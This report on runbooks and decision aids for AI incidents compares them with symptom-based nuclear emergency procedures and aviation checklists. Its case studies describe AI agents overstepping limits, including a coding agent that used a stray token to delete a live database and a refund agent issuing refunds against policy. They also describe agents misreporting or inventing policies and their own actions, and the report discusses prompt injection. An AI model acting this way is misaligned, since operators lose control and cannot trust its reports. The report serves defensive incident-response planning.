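# Runbooks and decision aids for responding to incidents in deployed AI systems

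## Runbooks, decision aids and what counts as an AI incident

A runbook is a set of step-by-step instructions for one kind of situation, written for the person who must act. Companies that operate software have long kept runbooks for outages and failed updates. They now also run AI systems that answer customers, write code and move money, and these systems can fail in ways other software does not. In this report, an AI incident is an event in which a deployed AI system causes harm, or comes close to causing it, because of an attack, misuse, a malfunction or actions nobody instructed it to take. Responders often have to act before anyone knows which of these was the cause.

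In an invented example, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent, an AI model connected to software tools that let it look up orders and send refunds through the retailer's payment provider. On a Sunday evening, the on-call engineer gets an alert. The agent has issued 140 refunds in an hour, about ten times the usual number, most of them to customers who never asked for one, and more are going out. She can cut off the agent's access to payments, which would also stop refunds the retailer owes. She can switch the agent off altogether, which would leave a few hundred people in a chat queue with nobody to answer them. A colleague edited the agent's instructions on Friday, so she could restore the earlier version, but that won't help if the edit didn't cause the fault.

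Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy, although nobody had hacked it and it was functioning as designed. By his account, one customer talked the agent into a refund and then left a glowing public review, after which the agent granted refunds more freely. He does not name the company and the story is second-hand, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

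### What each kind of aid is for

If the engineer decides to cut off payments, she needs to know which console to open, which key to revoke, who holds the permission, how to confirm that the refunds have stopped and whom to call if they have not. A runbook contains this information. AWS's *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023), part of the cloud provider's advice to its customers, defines a runbook as "a documented process to achieve a specific outcome", and its template has fields for tools, special permissions and an escalation contact.

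AWS treats a checklist as the simplest form of runbook, but the two terms are worth distinguishing. A checklist mainly reminds people what to do or confirm, and assumes they already know how. For example, the item "Copy the conversation logs before resetting anything" is useful only to someone who knows where to find the logs.

A playbook coordinates people by setting out who declares an incident, who writes to the affected customers and who may take the model offline. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, includes a sample table of responsibilities for taking a model offline. The incident commander is accountable for the decision, an AI engineer carries it out, the lawyers advise and the communications staff are informed. The coalition wants every playbook to include a checklist of immediate containment actions, so one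 kind of aid can be part of another.

Sources use "playbook" in different senses. AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues* treats a playbook as a guide to investigation. In its example, an on-call engineer at a fictional retailer uses one to trace a problem to a race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which two processes finish), then uses a runbook to relaunch the service. Splunk's *Introduction to Runbooks*, a software vendor's glossary, uses the word more broadly, for a general course of action with a strategic view of the problem. This report uses the broader sense, in which a playbook is a response plan that sets roles, decisions and communications and may call several runbooks.

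A decision aid helps a responder choose between actions. It may be a decision tree, a table of thresholds or an advisory program. For example, the retailer might have agreed in advance that if the agent sends 20 refunds without matching requests in ten minutes, whoever is on call cuts off payments without asking anyone first. Without such a rule, the engineer could have a perfect runbook for every possible action and still not know which one to use. AWS's sequence, in which responders investigate the cause and then use it to choose a runbook, gives her little help while the cause is unknown and the agent is still sending refunds.

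### The parts a responder can touch

An AI agent has several parts, often owned by different companies. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued guidance on agents. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the parts they list include the language model, the input stream, tools, permissions, external data, memory and an output stream. For the engineer on call, the most useful way to group these parts is by whether she can change them during the incident.

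| Part | What it is | What the engineer could do | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The trained model that produces text and selects actions | Move to an earlier version, if the developer still offers one | The developer; the deploying organisation picks from what is on offer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | Restore Thursday's text | The deploying organisation |
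| Harness | The software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act | Require human approval for each payment | The deploying organisation or an outside vendor |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call, such as "issue refund" | Disable refunds and keep order look-up | The deploying organisation, with the tool's supplier |
| Credentials | Keys and access tokens that open other systems | Revoke the payment key | The account holder and the company that issued the key |
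| Memory | Notes that carry over from earlier conversations | Copy it, then clear it | Whoever hosts the harness |
| Retrieved documents | Policies, order notes and web pages that the system fetches into a conversation | Withdraw a suspect page | The deploying organisation, though outsiders may have written the text |
| User access | Who may talk to the agent, and how often | Block accounts or slow the traffic | The deploying organisation |

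The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibility between "providers" and "consumers". Providers, who include model developers, agent developers and service hosts, are responsible for the model's robustness, safety training, infrastructure and standard guardrails. Consumers, meaning application developers and the organisations that use their applications, are responsible for prompts and context, filtering within the application, compliance monitoring and incident detection. The retailer must therefore detect problems in a model it cannot inspect.

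An incident in April 2026 involved at least four companies. PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms, was using Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the cloud host Railway. According to Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a Greek newspaper report that follows the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent hit a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment. It found an access token created for another purpose and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no bookings to look up, and Crane spent the day piecing records together from payment data, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday evening, Railway's chief executive restored everything within an hour from emergency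 backups that Railway did not offer publicly. Because PocketOS did not know these backups existed, it could not have included that step in a runbook.

Records, like controls, are split between the vendor and the deploying company. When a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, while the deploying company holds the logs of the systems on which the agent acted, according to the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. His company sells security services, but people with other interests raised the same issue at a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants discussed how vendors may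 control both the technical records and the means of repair, and that they wanted contracts to settle access to evidence beforehand.

### Four sources of incident

The same 140 refunds could come about in four ways.

Attacks include prompt injection, in which someone plants commands in material that a model processes as data. For example, someone hides an instruction in the free-text note on an order, and the agent reads the note and follows the instruction. Stealing a model and poisoning its training data are also attacks.

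In a misuse incident, the agent follows its rules correctly, but a fraud ring, for example, feeds it plausible false claims from hundreds of accounts. The line between misuse and attack is blurred, and a customer who argues the agent out of its refund policy could count as either.

In a malfunction, the agent misreads the policy or makes one up. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a support bot at Cursor told a developer in April 2025 that each subscription covered only one device, but Cursor had no such rule.

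In an *uninstructed action*, the agent exceeds its limits even though nobody told it to pay or tricked it into paying. For example, it might find a second payment key in a configuration file and use it to close complaints faster.

Incident classification schemes have been slow to create a separate category for AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, presented a split between intentional and unintentional incidents, and put "unauthorized decisions" with user error among the unintentional ones. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in a set of NIST slides titled *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories: AI as the object of an attack, and AI as the subject that causes harm through misuse or malfunction. They counted reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure used to judge a task but defeats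 the task's purpose, as malfunction. The Coalition for Secure AI listed "Rogue Agentic AI" in 2025, but its example was an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks.

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of agents, and defined an "SI control incident". (SI stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) According to lawyers writing in the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight.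 A near-miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, the agent's operator has a control incident and the other company has an intrusion.

The word "uninstructed" narrows that definition considerably. The agencies exclude actions that the operator or any adversary directed, so they count prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models as instructed. Their examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, but the refund agent's payments qualify only if no hidden instruction caused them, which the engineer cannot know on Sunday evening. By Crane's account, the PocketOS deletion fits the definition fairly well, although Railway's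 chief executive also pointed to a token with full permissions and an old interface that lacked delayed deletion.

The distinction still affects the response. An agent that misreads a policy will probably repeat the mistake through the same tool, so removing that tool stops it. If the agent has instead bypassed a limit, it may bypass the next one too, so the responder has to consider every credential it can reach.

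### Why ordinary software runbooks fit poorly

AWS's *Runbook* recommends runbooks for "well understood events". Some parts of responding to an AI incident meet that description. For example, an ordinary runbook works well for revoking a payment key, because the job is the same whether a person, a script or a model was using it. Runbooks are poorly suited to the diagnosis that is supposed to come first.

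Engineers usually begin a diagnosis by reproducing the fault. A language model may not produce the same output from the same input and system prompt, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to preserve the raw output of the original event. If the fault appears in one run out of 50, and the runs are independent, an engineer who replays one of the bad conversations ten times in a test copy will see no fault about 82 per cent of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). She would need about 150 replays to reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5 per cent. Even then, the test copy might lack whatever was in the agent's memory on Sunday.

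Isolating the faulty part is also hard. In August 2026 an airline passenger asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The assistant told her the return was still booked, but the refund record she posted shows both flights cancelled. *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, a post about her complaint on the travel blog View from the Wing, offers two explanations: the assistant submitted a cancellation of the whole ticket, or Delta's booking system treated a narrower request as one. These faults look identical from outside, but the first calls for a change to the assistant and the second for a change to the booking software. A fault can also come from a combination of parts when no single part is broken, such as a new model version that interprets an old prompt more literally.

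Ordinary software also has intermittent faults and tangled causes, as AWS's race condition shows. But the engineer in that example could relaunch the service and expect it to work, whereas relaunching the refund agent brings back the same model and prompt, and usually the same memory.

Conventional monitoring can also miss AI incidents because it watches for unresponsive servers, error rates and known patterns of attack. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* warns that an agent can exceed its task while staying within normal operating parameters. If an agent issues unwanted refunds, for example, the payment provider receives each one as a valid request with a valid key and returns a success code. Air Canada had no outage when its chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The policy did not exist, and in February 2024 a Canadian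 tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST concluded in its report on the May workshop that response life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

### What the responder cannot see

These difficulties come from a hidden state, meaning a condition of the system that matters for the response but that people can only infer. The engineer can see refunds, logs and text. She also needs to know why the agent is sending the money and whether it will continue after she closes one route, but she cannot observe either directly.

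She can ask the agent, and it will answer fluently, but the answer may not be accurate. When Crane asked the agent at PocketOS for an explanation, it produced what he called a written confession, saying it had guessed where it should have checked. That text may describe what happened inside the model, or it may equally be the kind of apology a language model writes when someone confronts it with a deleted database. Delta's assistant clearly described its own action, but the refund record contradicted its description.

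Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) writes that existing response frameworks do not adequately deal with "unobservable decision rationales", and that responders who cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. For the retailer, that would mean closing the whole chat service over a fault in one order note. The opposite error would be to restore Thursday's prompt and treat the incident as resolved once refunds had paused for twenty minutes.

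## Procedures that start from symptoms instead of a diagnosis

Nuclear operators cannot look inside a running reactor, so they infer the state of the fuel from temperatures, pressures and water levels. Until 1979, emergency procedures assumed that the crew would identify the fault within the first few minutes. That year's accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, showed how badly that assumption could fail, and later procedures let a crew act on its readings before it knows the cause.

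### Three Mile Island

In a pressurized-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, pumps circulate water through the core and the steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. High pressure keeps the water in this primary circuit from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer holds a cushion of steam that regulates the pressure, and operators used the tank's water level to judge how much water the whole circuit held. Radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the core needs cooling long after shutdown.

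At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. According to the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, pressure in the primary circuit rose and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened after three seconds. The reactor shut down at eight seconds. The valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and the circuit lost water through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

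A light on the control panel showed whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it, not whether the valve was actually open. When the light went out, the operators mistakenly concluded that the valve had closed. The temperature in the drain pipe beyond the valve was better evidence. It reached 285°F (about 140°C), and one of the plant's procedures gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But the crew dismissed the reading because they believed a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time and had grown used to high temperatures.

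The water level in the pressurizer misled the operators more seriously. Emergency pumps had started automatically as the pressure fell and were pushing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the circuit. Water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam forced water up into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the circuit as a whole was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, because without a steam cushion they would lose their usual control of the pressure. They switched off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. This would have been reasonable if the valve had been closed, as they believed.

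Closed valves were also keeping backup water from reaching the steam generators, and the crew did not discover this second fault until eight minutes into the accident. They diagnosed it correctly and fixed it, but the relief valve stayed open. The circuit lost more than a third of its water in the first 100 minutes. At 6.22 a.m. the crew stopped the leak by closing another valve on the same line as the relief valve, but by then the top of the core had been above the water for some time. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

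The commission found the relevant procedures so confusing that operators could have read them as supporting the wrong actions they took. It also found that in September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, and that the operators there had cut back the emergency water too. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox asked for clearer instructions to the company's customers, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

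The margin to boiling, or subcooling, would have given the crew a reason to keep the water flowing even if they never suspected the valve. It is the number of degrees by which water is below its boiling point at the current pressure. Kelly and Williams (1981), in *Abnormal transient operating procedures for nuclear power plants*, plotted the first 20 minutes of the accident on a display of temperature against pressure. The margin disappeared between the third and fourth minutes, and the operators cut back the injection about a minute later. By the twentieth minute, heat was passing to the steam generators almost normally again, but the plot still showed no margin to boiling. Kelly worked for Babcock & Wilcox and was recommending this kind of display, and he and Williams drew the plot with hindsight. It shows that the information was available, but not that a crew with more than 100 alarms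 going off would have noticed it.

### From events to symptoms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded in its *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) that the main deficiency revealed by the Three Mile Island accident was inattention to the people who ran the plants. The industry had concentrated on safe design, and designers had tried to rely on operators as little as possible in the first minutes of an emergency. This left the plants vulnerable when operators did have to act.

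The procedures of the time were event-based. A plant had separate procedures for loss of feedwater, a broken steam line, loss of coolant and other events, and operators had to memorise the symptoms and immediate actions in each. They decided which event had happened, took the memorised actions, and then opened the matching procedure for the next steps.

As Kelly and Williams point out, this meant that the diagnosis had to be right at the start. An operator who mistook a small loss of coolant for a small steam-line break would follow the wrong procedure, and by the time he realised, he would be well into the accident and possibly confused. Some events had no procedure. When events occurred together, their procedures could give conflicting instructions, with no rule for choosing between them. Writing a procedure for every combination would have made the right one harder to find. Kelly and Williams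 thought that most operators would probably first bring the plant under control using training and intuition, then find the closest procedure and check whether they had missed anything.

To find an alternative, Babcock & Wilcox's engineers compared existing procedures to see what the plant's emergencies had in common. Almost no alarm identified a single event, but every emergency involved a reactor trip, a rapid shutdown of the chain reaction, so the engineers made the trip the entry condition for the new guidelines. They then traced many sequences of equipment failure and operator error, studied real plant events, and ran computer simulations to fill the gaps. They found that the many different failures affected the flow of heat in a few common patterns.

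The guidelines covered three symptoms: too little margin to boiling, too little heat passing from the primary circuit to the steam generators, and too much heat passing to them. For each, they gave actions that did not depend on the cause. If the margin to boiling disappeared, for example, the operator made every effort to restore it, whether the water was escaping through a cracked pipe or a stuck valve. Kelly and Williams expected the operator to find the original fault while doing this.

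After the accident, the NRC required this kind of procedure through item I.C.1 of its action plan. According to the NRC's *Task I.C*, the broader aim was to make operators' actions technically correct, explicit and easy to understand. The item covered small losses of coolant, inadequate core cooling, other accidents, and checks on the reactor makers' analyses. According to a draft NRC review plan (2002), I.C.1 meant that operators at a plant without generic guidelines had to be able to use its procedures "without first having diagnosed the specific event".

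The technical steps also had to be usable. NUREG-0899, published by the NRC in September 1982, explained how to prepare emergency procedures and recommended that each plant have its own writers' guide, so that different writers would use the same format and wording. That December, the NRC (1982) sent all plant operators a letter that covered the upgraded procedures together with safety displays and reviews of control-room design. The connection was fairly obvious after Three Mile Island, since a step that tells the operator to check a valve depends on the valve's indicator being accurate.

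It is hard to tell from the NRC's figures how much safer this made the plants. For the part of I.C.1 that checked the reactor makers' analyses, a contractor estimated that core melts at pressurized-water reactors would fall from 8.2 to 7.3 per 100,000 reactor-years, about 11 per cent. But the contractor had assumed a 7 per cent reduction in operator error and a 4.5 per cent gain from other improvements, and the estimate follows from those assumptions. Simulator studies of crews offer more direct evidence.

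### Inside a Westinghouse-type set

Westinghouse produced generic guidelines that many plants adapted. Northern States Power Company's *Emergency Operating Procedures Generation Package* (1983), for instance, says that the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota would draft its new procedures from the Westinghouse guidelines of 5 July 1982 and update them as Westinghouse revised its guidelines. Set points and other details vary between plants, but the structure is similar.

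The crew enters the first procedure when the reactor trips or emergency cooling starts, or when the readings show that either should have happened, so nobody has to choose a procedure. They begin with a few immediate actions that they know by heart. They verify that the reactor and turbine have tripped and that the emergency electrical supply has power, and they check whether emergency cooling is running or needs to be.

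Each step has two columns. The left column gives an action and the response the operator should see. The right column, headed "response not obtained", gives the alternative. In the step that verifies the reactor trip, for example, the left column might list two checks: that the control rods are at the bottom of the core and that neutron readings are falling. If either check fails, the operator follows the right column and trips the reactor by hand. If that also fails, the operator moves to a procedure for a reactor that will not shut down. Any step may fail, so the procedure sets out in advance what the operator does next. The format also makes the operator look for a result after each action, whereas someone following an ordinary list of instructions might press the button and move on.

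The diagnostic branches begin only after the most urgent checks are complete. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes the same general order, in which operators verify the automatic actions, follow a set logic to select a procedure, and use it to bring the plant to a lasting safe condition. In a Westinghouse-type set of procedures, an uncontrolled fall in pressure in one steam generator leads to a procedure for isolating it. Radiation on the steam side suggests a ruptured tube and leads to a different procedure. Rising pressure, radiation or water level in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, suggests that the primary circuit is leaking into it. These procedures are still specific to an event, so Westinghouse kept diagnosis but moved it later and tied each conclusion to particular readings.

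The set also has rules about when to stop emergency cooling, which address the mistake made at Three Mile Island. A crew may stop the injection only if several readings support it, typically an adequate margin to boiling, a working route for heat through the steam generators, stable or rising pressure in the primary circuit, and enough water in the pressurizer. Under these rules, the pressurizer level alone would not have justified cutting the flow at Three Mile Island, because the margin to boiling had gone and the steam generators were receiving no water.

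A crew could still choose the wrong branch, or something else could break after they choose the right one. So someone in the control room keeps checking six safety functions, which are conditions that must hold whatever caused the problem.

| Safety function | What the crew needs to know | Typical readings |
|---|---|---|
| Subcriticality | Has the chain reaction stopped, and is it staying stopped? | Neutron level and its rate of change |
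| Core cooling | Is water carrying heat away from the fuel? | Temperature at the core exit, margin to boiling, water level in the reactor vessel |
| Heat sink | Can the steam generators take the heat? | Their water level, feedwater flow and steam pressure |
| Integrity | Could rapid cooling under high pressure crack the reactor vessel? | Temperature of the returning water, pressure |
| Containment | Is the building able to hold what has leaked? | Pressure, radiation and water level in the building |
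| Inventory | Is there a suitable amount of water in the primary circuit? | Level in the pressurizer and the reactor vessel |

Each function has a status tree, a short series of yes/no questions that ends in a colour and, unless the colour is green, the name of a procedure. Green means the function is satisfactory, yellow means it is slightly off normal, orange means it is under severe challenge, and red means it is under extreme challenge and needs action at once. The table lists the functions in order of priority. A red in core cooling comes before a red in containment, but any red comes before any orange.

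Suppose a steam generator tube has ruptured and the crew is following the procedure for that event to cool the plant. The main coolant pumps have stopped. The operator monitoring the safety functions reaches the core-cooling tree and goes through it with these invented readings and typical set points.

| Question | Reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the core exit temperature below 1,200°F (about 650°C)? | 740°F | Yes |
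| Is there an adequate margin to boiling? | No margin | No |
| Is at least one main coolant pump running? | All stopped | No |
| Is the core exit temperature below 700°F (about 370°C)? | 740°F | No |
| Is the water in the reactor vessel above a set mark? | Just above it | Yes: orange |

He finishes the other trees in case one of them is red. If none is, the crew suspends the tube-rupture procedure and starts the one for degraded core cooling, even though it correctly diagnosed a ruptured tube. If the water then falls below the mark, the same tree ends in red, and the crew moves to a more drastic procedure. A core exit temperature of 1,200°F would have produced a red at the first question. Once the function has recovered, the crew follows the procedure's instructions for what to do next, which is often to resume the interrupted work.

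Crews do not always act on the trees. When a plant has lost all alternating-current power, the crew keeps checking the trees but stays in the blackout procedure, because the procedures for restoring safety functions rely on pumps that have no electricity. The heat-sink tree can also turn red because operators have deliberately reduced the feedwater while following another procedure. The heat-sink procedure includes a caution against carrying it out in that case. The tree's rating does not depend on what caused the condition, which is usually an advantage, but someone must still recognise the cases where the cause matters.

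*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* accepts that the new function-based approaches could in theory produce effective guidance, but warns that different accidents may look alike to a crew that watches only a few symptoms. Keeping some event-specific procedures is one way to deal with this. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes two tracks of procedures at the Canadian station Point Lepreau. One deals with events that the operators recognise. The other covers conditions such as critical safety parameters outside their limits, so operators have a procedure to follow even when they don't know what has broken.

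### The French approach: from the state of the plant to a strategy

France went further and used the plant's condition to choose the initial procedure. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report for a reactor that the French reactor maker and state-backed electricity company proposed to build in the UK, calls this the state-oriented approach. It is based on the observation that failures can combine in unlimited ways but lead to a limited number of physical states. If the procedures cover those states, nobody has to foresee every way of reaching them.

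The approach also has six functions when the primary circuit is closed, though they differ from Westinghouse's. Three concern the primary side: whether the chain reaction is under control, how much water there is, and whether heat is leaving. Two concern the integrity of the steam generators and the water in them, and the sixth is the integrity of the containment. The operator selects one strategy based on the condition of all six. There are eight strategies for accidents with a closed primary circuit, six for less serious incidents, three for an open circuit, and one for the pool that holds used fuel.

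If the primary circuit is severely short of water, for example, the strategy is to inject as much water as possible while cooling the circuit and lowering its pressure. If the circuit has enough water but too little heat is leaving, the operators remove the heat another way, by feeding in cold water and letting hot water out. If a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, the crew would choose a strategy based on the effects on water and heat, without needing to know about the valve. Some causes still have their own strategy. A ruptured steam generator tube has one because the damage lets radioactive water out of the primary circuit, which changes what the operators should do.

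In a Westinghouse-type set, the status trees interrupt a recovery procedure when a function deteriorates. The French approach has no separate event procedure to interrupt. Its operators assess the state, act, and assess it again, changing strategy if the state has changed. AREVA NP and EDF argue that this helps people recover from errors of commission, which are harmful actions rather than omissions. Operators made such an error at Three Mile Island when they cut the emergency cooling. A crew using the French approach would have reassessed the state and found the margin to boiling still missing, and the procedure would have directed it to add more water.

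The proposed reactor also has a computer program that makes the assessment continuously, using redundant measurements in case a sensor fails. It recommends a strategy, which the operators carry out, and sounds an alarm when the recommendation changes. Operators can check which readings led to the current result by opening a page that shows the whole logic diagram with the path highlighted. The two companies say that the program reduces workload and the risk of misdiagnosis, but they were seeking approval for the reactor, and crews had not yet used the program there.

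### When the core is already damaged

All these procedures are meant to prevent serious damage to the core. If the core overheats anyway, the crew switches to severe accident guidelines, which are meant to limit the damage and keep radioactive material inside the containment. AREVA NP and EDF base this switch on the temperature at the core exit or, if that temperature can't be measured, on the radiation dose rate in the containment. The crew does not return to the emergency procedures if the temperature later falls, because the damaged fuel would not recover and those procedures are written for a core that is still largely intact.

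In Westinghouse-type plants, crews typically switch to the severe accident guidelines when the core exit temperature stays above 1,200°F despite their attempts to lower it. A technical support team then evaluates the options, and the control room carries out the actions. Under the guidelines, the team considers whether the equipment for each option is available, what good the action would do, what harm it might do, and whether they can reduce that harm. They also consider what would happen if nobody acted.

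The reason for this change is that a good action in one damaged state can be dangerous in another. Before the core is damaged, adding water is nearly always right. Once the core is extremely hot, adding water may still be the best choice, but steam reacts with the hot metal around the fuel and produces hydrogen, which can explode. If pressure threatens to rupture the containment, the team can open a vent, which releases some radioactive material to avoid a larger release later. Writing a fixed step would mean deciding these trade-offs before anyone knew how much hydrogen there was or whether people nearby had left.

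The information also gets worse. Analysts are less certain how a melting core behaves, and instruments may be operating in conditions they were not designed for, as water-level gauges were at Fukushima in 2011. A similar problem had occurred earlier at Three Mile Island, where the computer printed question marks for core temperatures above 700°F. When technicians measured the sensors by hand, some showed more than 2,000°F, and their supervisors did not trust the readings. A status tree is little help to a crew in that position, because the crew needs readings it trusts to answer the tree's questions.

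Severe accident guidelines still save time because they give the likely benefits and harms of each option, along with simple calculations the team may need, all worked out in advance. The people on duty have to weigh the options but don't have to come up with them.

### What the method needs, and what an AI system offers

Symptom-based procedures depend on a short list of safety functions. The list can be short for a reactor because a reactor has one dominant hazard, the release of radioactive material, and a few barriers that contain it. AI agents share no such hazard. The retailer's refund agent from the opening example could lose money, reveal someone's orders or mislead a customer, while a coding agent could delete a database. A list for all agents would probably be too vague to use, but a short list is realistic for one agent with known tools. It could include a condition such as "every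 refund matches a customer's request".

Such a list of safety functions is only as complete as the organisation's knowledge of what the agent can reach. If someone had written the list for the PocketOS agent based on the access it was supposed to have, they could easily have left out the live database.

The method also depends on known physics. Water at a given pressure boils at a known temperature, and heat that does not leave the core makes it hotter. Engineers can therefore predict what adding water will do without knowing what caused the shortage, and they can test the steps on a simulator of a plant that will stay much the same for decades. No comparable law connects an agent's past outputs to its next action. An agent that loses one tool may stop or look for another way to do its task. The deploying company may also change the model within months, and patterns that engineers found in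 the old model may no longer hold.

The systems around the model are more predictable than the model itself. Every completed refund takes money from an account, and a payment provider that has cancelled a key should reject any request that uses it, regardless of why the agent sent the request. The symptom-based method should therefore transfer best to steps that act on permissions, payments and data. There is much weaker support for steps that depend on how the model will react, such as instructing the agent to stop.

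The last requirement is instruments that track the safety functions, and AI systems have both good and bad ones. If the refund agent writes that it has stopped paying customers, its message is no better evidence than the light at Three Mile Island. A console that shows the payment key as revoked is also weak evidence, because payments already in a queue may still go out. The engineer needs the payment provider's record of money leaving the account, and she should keep watching it after she revokes the key. For this function, that record may well be better than any instrument the operators had in 1979, since it directly tracks the payments she is trying to stop.

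She has no such instrument for the model's internal state. Engineers know from physics and testing how core exit temperature relates to fuel temperature, within limits. Nobody has established a comparably reliable relationship between an agent's text and what it will do next. A status tree could therefore show her that no unexplained refund has gone out for an hour, but not whether the refunds would start again if she gave the agent a new key.

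## How checklists help people in a crisis, and when they mislead them

A procedure can start from the right symptoms and still fail because someone skips a line, turns to the wrong page or never opens it. Aviation researchers have studied these failures for decades. In randomised trials by medical researchers, teams handled simulated emergencies much better with checklists than without them, but the checklists matched the emergencies. Accident reports and studies of reactor crews describe what people do when the checklist doesn't match.

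### What written steps do for someone under stress

People under stress leave out steps they know well, especially after an interruption. Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, blames distraction, fatigue, overload and complacency for the steps that flight crews miss. Written steps help because they stay on the page even when the reader's attention is elsewhere. Suppose the retailer's engineer gets a call from her manager just as she cancels the refund agent's payment key. She knows she has to confirm that the refunds have stopped, but after a ten-minute call she may believe she has already done it.

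A list also settles the order of the steps in advance. If the engineer clears the agent's memory before copying it, there will be nothing left to copy. Someone using a runbook on a Sunday evening probably doesn't have time to think about such dependencies, but its author does.

Two people can share a checklist, with one reading and the other acting. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA of how airline crews used their checklists for routine stages of a flight, such as take-off and landing, describes two methods. In the first, a pilot reads out each item and someone carries it out before they move to the next. In the second, called challenge and response, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then calls out each item while the other checks it and answers, so that they catch what they forgot. Emergency checklists mostly use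 the first method, since few crews have practised a rare emergency often enough to start from memory.

Challenge and response can become automatic. PRISM (2023), an aviation safety consultancy, quotes a NASA observation that pilots often gave the correct answer as soon as they heard the challenge, without checking the item, particularly in busy phases such as the approach to landing. It also quotes investigators who found less than a second between challenges and answers. Degani and Wiener recommend answering with the actual setting or value instead of a word like "set" or "checked". An engineer who has to read out the number of refunds in the last five minutes must at least look at that number. If she is the only person on duty, a colleague could read her the steps over the phone and listen for the number.

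### Length, memory, branches and wording

Emergency checklists are harder to design than routine ones because the designer must guess what the crew will face. *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* (Burian, 2006) found that developers had little human-factors research to draw on and relied on aircraft system requirements, precedent and their own judgement. In another NASA study, *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian interviewed pilots who had been in incidents and accidents, watched crews in simulators and analysed the checklists. The study found that many of the developers' beliefs about when and how crews would use a checklist were wrong.

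How long a checklist should be is an old dispute. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1991), a systems engineer may argue that a checklist for confirming the aircraft's configuration should cover every item, while a psychologist may argue for one that suits the limits of human attention. As a compromise, Degani and Wiener suggest dividing a long checklist into shorter ones and putting the most critical items near the start, where an interruption is less likely to cut them off.

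A small surgical study supports their concern about items near the end. Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues (2024), in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, tested a checklist for operations that drain fluid from around the brain. Teams covered every item in only nine of 16 operations. Most of the missed items were in the last two parts, before closing the wound and before the patient left, and the researchers suggest this is because the end of an operation has no obvious moment to stop and read. Teams also followed their existing general surgical checklist slightly less well. The drop was not statistically significant, but the researchers worried that the new list had distracted people from the old one. A company that writes a separate runbook for every possible AI failure may have the same problem.

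Some actions are too urgent to wait while someone finds the right page of a checklist. Pilots and reactor operators memorize a few of these, such as putting on oxygen masks when the cabin loses pressure. Memory is least reliable in emergencies, so the list of memorized actions has to be very short. The refund engineer might memorize only one, cutting off payments, and the runbook's first step would then be to confirm that she had done it correctly.

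A branch point in a checklist sends the reader to different steps depending on a measurement or the answer to a question. This lets her skip steps that don't apply, but she may take the wrong branch or lose her place. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) examines this problem and others, including what helps pilots find the right checklist and complete only the items relevant to their situation.

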